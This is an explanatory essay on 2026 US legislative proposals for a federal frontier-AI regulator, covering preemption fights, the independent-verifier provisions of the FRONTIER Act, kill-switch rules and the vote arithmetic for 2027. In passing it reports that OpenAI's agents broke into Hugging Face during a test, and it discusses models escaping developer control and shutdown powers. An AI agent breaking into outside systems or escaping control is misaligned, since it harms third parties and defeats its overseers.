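In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which makes large developers hire independent auditors, a requirement that California and New York had dropped. The bill does not set up a system for licensing those auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Virginia's legislature considered a licensing system that year, under which the state would have approved private organizations to check AI developers, but the law it enacted, SB 384, only asks a legislative commission to study the idea.

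## 2026: Federal plans for an AI regulator

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration wanted to override state AI laws and was asking Congress for light national rules. By early December, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, and members had introduced three bills to create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in force. The same members were also considering several specific AI rules, so 2026 is the closest AI policy has come to a direct comparison of the two approaches. No bill had passed by December 5, but the sponsors' choices and their opponents' reactions are already informative.

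### Oversight without a statute

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget reconciliation bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

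In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already displace state AI laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

Meanwhile the administration had become more worried about AI itself. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that on June 2 the White House issued an order asking developers to give it early access to their models for a voluntary review. In the same month, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly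 pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. After that, developers had little reason to assume they would go unregulated without an AI statute.

The administration also reportedly considered an industry watchdog modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body that most American stockbrokers must join. It writes rules, examines its members and fines them, under SEC supervision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for business interests, both objected to a version for AI.

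The main constitutional difficulty with such a body is that, under the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the telephone subsidy fund, a public agency must keep the final say. A federal appeals court in Washington applied a similar idea in November 2024, when it stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC reviewed the decision.

An AI version of FINRA would therefore need an agency above it with the legal power and expertise to overrule it, and no such agency exists. It would also need a statute making membership compulsory, like the one Congress passed for brokers in 1983. The government would not have to hire most of the examiners itself, but Congress would still have to create a regulator.

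Pressure for legislation grew in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12 calling for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him. In response, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

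Later that month he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, as voluntary. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, believes profit and competition make voluntary promises hard to keep.

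By December the White House also had a Super Intelligence Force, which gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, a requirement for approval before release. If so, the White House has used pressure to get something close to the strictest power in any of the bills. Companies probably comply because Washington can hurt them in other ways, as when the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

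Howell and Lewis found this pattern of presidents acting alone while Congress is divided. But the next president can drop the arrangement on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule.

### The Great American AI Act

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered research funding, workforce training, cybersecurity and fraud as well as frontier AI. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, presents these duties as the leading state laws raised to a national standard.

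The draft proposed only a modest structural change. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the draft would have written CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into law with $100 million a year for three years. The center's guidelines would have remained voluntary. Hardly anyone attacked this provision.

Critics attacked the draft's preemption provision, which would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. It would not have affected general laws or rules on how people use AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the supporters. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, opposed the draft, as did the consumer groups Public Citizen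 and Public Knowledge. Some industry groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

House Democrats also disagreed with one another. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that some wanted to compromise with Republicans and others wanted sweeping regulation. Ted Lieu of California, who had led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte, joined the co-chairs of a Democratic commission in saying that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that the harm from its preemption, as written, would outweigh the good from the rest.

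The draft was also so broad that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have stalled it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

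### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors put the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and strengthened them. They introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write binding rules, receive incident reports and license private organizations, called independent verification organizations, to examine the largest developers.

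A company's duties would increase with its size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Every developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A developer that also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years would publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit. If a developer had over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed verifier would assess it continuously and could access its records at any time.

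The verifier would have to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, which the bill defines as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whether they do is probably the most contested question in AI policy, and the bill leaves it to private organizations, under rules that an official would write within 180 days. This fits the account by Aranson and colleagues of a legislature that hands a conflict to somebody else.

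The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the flaw and the developer had ignored its advice. This addresses part of the worry about competing private certifiers that Dean Ball acknowledged in 2025. However, verifiers could still have a reason to be lenient, because being strict could lose them clients long before a failure led to a revoked license.

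The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop building, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The secretary would need fresh findings to renew a final order. Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

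Several clauses protect the companies:

- The secretary would have the burden of justifying an order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court.
- No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company that had watched Washington suspend Anthropic's models in June might value this clause highly.
- The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Anthropic had asked California for the same one-way rule in 2024.

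The July bill also narrowed preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill named no state, but its summary listed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

Nine organizations praised the bill in a release from Trahan's office. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that campaigns for a single national standard, was not among them. Some of the support came from groups that wanted a larger role for verifiers. The head of one such group, Fathom, praised the prospect of a "competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces.

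Anthropic drafted an alternative and was showing it to members of Congress by October. It used almost the same definition of a catastrophe, but the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge before anyone could halt a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Bullock said on X that it was reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In terms of the opponent's calculation described in the theories of delegation, Anthropic had accepted a regulator and was trying to limit the worst that the regulator could do.

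On November 19, after the elections, Trahan outlined a revision of the bill under which federal law would displace only weaker state laws. Politico reported that she would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

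The timing suggests why the bill changed. In July Trahan needed Obernolte because his party controlled the House, and preemption was one of the concessions she made for his support. From January she won't need him to pass a bill there, although she will still need Republicans in the Senate.

### The three bills of December

Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act came out in the first days of December. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, wrote the SAFE draft with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Hashim and colleagues find that both proposals are similar in structure to Trahan's revised bill. All three would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department and give it the power to block dangerous models.

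| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican sponsor | None so far | None | Maloy |
| Regulator | New office in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with new powers for CAISI |
| Power to block models | Orders against dangerous models | No release without approval | Secretary can block a release or issue emergency orders |
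| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing agency that Sam Altman described to senators in 2023. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE draft as the strongest, partly because it would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people.

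The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources it puts into new models, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough to ban fully automated AI research. The statute would not have to mention such a ban, because it would leave the decision to CAISI. A member of Congress could therefore vote for the draft without voting on whether to slow AI down, but companies would still see what the clause allows and fight it.

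In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy stresses clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Nine months earlier, the White House had killed a bill in Utah's legislature that would have set such safeguards. Protecting state power may therefore attract some Republicans, though others want a federal law only because it would preempt state laws.

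The SAFE draft's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider 18 months far too long at the current rate of progress. Under the July FRONTIER text, developers' main duties would begin a year after enactment.

The 18-month delay might have a political use, though. If Congress passed the draft in the summer of 2027, most of it would take effect around the end of 2028, a few weeks before a new president takes office. Democrats who don't trust the Trump administration to run an AI regulator could hope that the next administration would run it instead. Nothing suggests that the sponsors chose the delay for this reason.

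None of the three bills proposes a separate agency. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposes one in a framework she has not introduced as a bill. Her National AI Charter Authority would license AI companies the way regulators charter national banks, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. Members of Congress would have to vote on individual companies, a kind of decision that legislators usually create agencies to avoid.

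### Specific rules in the same Congress

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The rule is specific, but the Department of Homeland Security would fill in the details within 90 days and could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

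The bill shows how a specific rule can fail to cover the problem it was written for. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. Lieu said in November that Congress could still pass the bill before the session ended, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

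Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the strictest rule, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Even this bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had proposed an approach in March that relied mostly on the courts. Her draft would let people sue developers for harm under rules like those for defective products, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026). The draft would displace some state AI laws but allow states to give people more protection.

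Limits on chip exports advanced furthest. In December 2025 the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee responded in January by approving the AI OVERWATCH Act, 42 to 2. As introduced, the bill would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain export licenses and let it block each one by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. That check was weak because a president can veto a joint resolution.

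Members of Congress revised the AI OVERWATCH Act into a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, and worked to attach it and similar measures to the annual defense authorization bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

The chip measure changed from a review procedure to a flat ban as public anger rose. The opposite happened in 1934, when the stock exchanges had time to organize and fixed rules were replaced by a commission's discretion. The chip measure also had advantages that most specific rules lack. It was attached to a must-pass defense bill, the customers who would lose were foreign, and the company with the most to lose was in disgrace. It was not yet law, and the House had already passed its version of the defense bill without a similar provision.

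### Supporters and opponents

Few of these proposals divide people by their view of agencies. Preemption divides them more, and the sides do not match the parties.

| Proposal | Support | Opposition or doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House, two technology trade groups | Unions, consumer groups, some industry groups, Lieu |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Obernolte and Trahan, groups that favor independent verifiers | Democrats who reject a federal ceiling on state laws |
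| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Obernolte has not signed on |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Two Democrats and one Republican | Likely from those who want one national standard |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | No committee vote yet |
| Chip export limits | Leaders of both parties in the House | Nvidia had lobbied to sell to China, and Trump had let it |

The industry argues that companies cannot comply with dozens of different state laws. Broadband Breakfast cites a CCIA estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions about how much preemption would speed up adoption. In November, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Democratic leaders to choose committee chairs who reject preemption of stronger state laws. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy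 Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the groups also wanted binding rules in place of voluntary pledges.

State laws affect how both sides bargain over a federal regulator. Companies already face California's SB 53 and will soon face New York's RAISE Act. They could benefit from a federal regulator that replaced these laws, but would only take on more duties if the laws stayed in place. Advocates can see this too, so they have little reason to give up the state laws early.

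A less prominent dispute is over who in Congress will write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI in November, while Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint panel of both chambers. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, reports that Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already filed a resolution for a select committee with power to subpoena executives.

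Current and incoming committee chairs were less enthusiastic. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quotes Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, as wanting to "see the specifics". Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Semafor reported that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their committees' jurisdictions. Chuck Schumer won re-election as the Senate Democrats' leader over Van Hollen on December 1 without saying whether he supported the idea.

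The proposed committee would change how Congress is organized and would have no power over any company, but people who stood to lose from it still resisted. The Navy had defended its territory in the same way. The dispute also directly affects the bills, because a regulator with a wide mandate needs approval from more committees than a narrow rule does.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and likely its next chair, published her own framework in October. She would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards and require audits before release. As outlined in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, her plan relies on this existing institute and does not call for a new regulator. If she becomes chair, any bill to create one in the Commerce Department will probably have to go through her committee.

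### Opinion polls

Most Americans want more AI regulation but have shown little preference about its form. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Hendrix. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. Neither question was about an agency or a particular rule.

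A 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked separately about a new federal agency for AI and about government testing before certain uses. Majorities in both parties favored each proposal. British respondents in 2026 likewise supported both a regulator and legal powers for the existing institute.

A poll in which large majorities approve of every proposal doesn't show which ones would survive a campaign against them. In the 1970s, the proposed consumer protection agency had much more support among the public than in Congress, at least according to its advocates, and opponents defeated it by talking about bureaucracy. Opponents would make the same argument against an AI regulator, but not against a ban on selling chips to China.

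### The votes in 2027

From January, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, to the Republicans' 173 in the latest count. They will be able to pass a bill in the House even if 41 of their own members vote against it. In the Senate, they will need four Republicans to end debate, even if every Democrat votes yes.

A moderate bill may be able to win four Republican votes. Josh Hawley of Missouri co-sponsored a mandatory testing program in 2025, and Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". WLRN also lists John Thune, the Republican leader, among the senators reviving an earlier AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. But Cruz championed the moratorium on state laws, so to win his vote the sponsors might have to give up the provision their own supporters care about most.

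A veto would make the task much harder, and Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators (a quarter of the party's senators) and 31 Republican representatives (18 percent of its House members). If Democrats also win the three House seats missing from that count, they will need 28 Republican representatives.

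The Republicans who have backed AI safety proposals fall far short of the number needed. In the House, Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana backed the June draft, Moran backed the kill switch, and Maloy backed the SAFE draft. Mike Lawler of New York sponsored a bill asking for guidelines on AI agents. These six members are split among four proposals, and some may not be back in January. Houchin wanted one national standard in place of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", so she is unlikely to join Trahan in backing the new version.

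Three routes avoid the need for a two-thirds majority or make it easier to reach:

- **A deal with Trump.** His March framework asked for a national standard, so he might sign a law that preempted state rules. He has also built an oversight system of his own that a statute could make permanent. But full preemption would probably lose more Democrats than it gained Republicans.
- **The defense bill.** A provision inside it is harder to veto and easier to override. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, and Congress overrode him within days, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. However, negotiators can leave a provision out before the vote, as they did with cyberattack reporting in 2021.
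- **Another disaster.** The Hugging Face breach produced bills within two days but no law within four months. A worse incident could bring in Republicans who now defer to the president, as the crash of 1929 and the attacks of 2001 changed what Congress would accept.

Each of these routes is as open to a specific rule as to a regulator. The chip measure is already on the second one.

### Whether a regulator would divide its opponents

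The conditions under which an agency can get past interest groups are only partly met. The largest AI companies have little doubt that the burden would fall on them. Thresholds such as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending identify a handful of companies, and each can see that a regulator might stop its most valuable product. The same thresholds give almost everyone else less reason to worry. A bank or retailer that uses AI would have no obligations under these bills, so protests from unrelated industries, like a razor company's objection to stock exchange rules in 1934, are less likely.

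The large developers also have an unusual reason to accept a regulator. Companies that defeated the consumer protection agency in the 1970s went back to regulators they knew, but AI companies that defeat these bills would still face state laws, an accord with no legal limits and a White House that has already suspended one company's models. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines, hearings and court review could look attractive by comparison. Anthropic's draft suggests that at least one company sees it that way, though only if a judge can check the regulator's decisions about its models.

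Splitting the opposition by jurisdiction works poorly for these bills because they put the regulator in one department and cover one kind of company, which gives the developers a common interest. The bills' potential supporters are divided, since unions and consumer groups refuse the preemption that would bring in trade associations and some Republicans. The committees are also divided.

The bills can still offer something to many of the groups that could block them. Verifiers get a market, state attorneys general could enforce parts of the July FRONTIER text, and developers get hearings and limits on emergency orders. Sponsors withdrew the largest possible concession, preemption, in November because they judged that the Democrats it would lose mattered more than the Republicans and companies it would win. That judgment is sound in the House, which has 259 Democrats, but it may not be in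 the Senate, where the bills need four Republicans, or given that Trump could veto them.

The loss of agency independence makes the decision harder for Democrats. The head of any regulator created in 2027 would answer to Trump until January 2029, and after the Slaughter ruling Congress probably could not prevent him from firing that official. Epstein and O'Halloran would expect Congress to delegate less under these conditions, but the SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act would delegate a great deal. Their sponsors may be writing for the next president, or publishing demands they expect to reduce.

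Stronger state laws are Democrats' best protection in the meantime, because California and New York can keep enforcing theirs if a hostile commerce secretary does nothing. Democrats therefore have a practical reason to refuse full preemption, apart from any principle about states' rights. Refusing it would also deny the companies the benefit they most wanted from a federal regulator.
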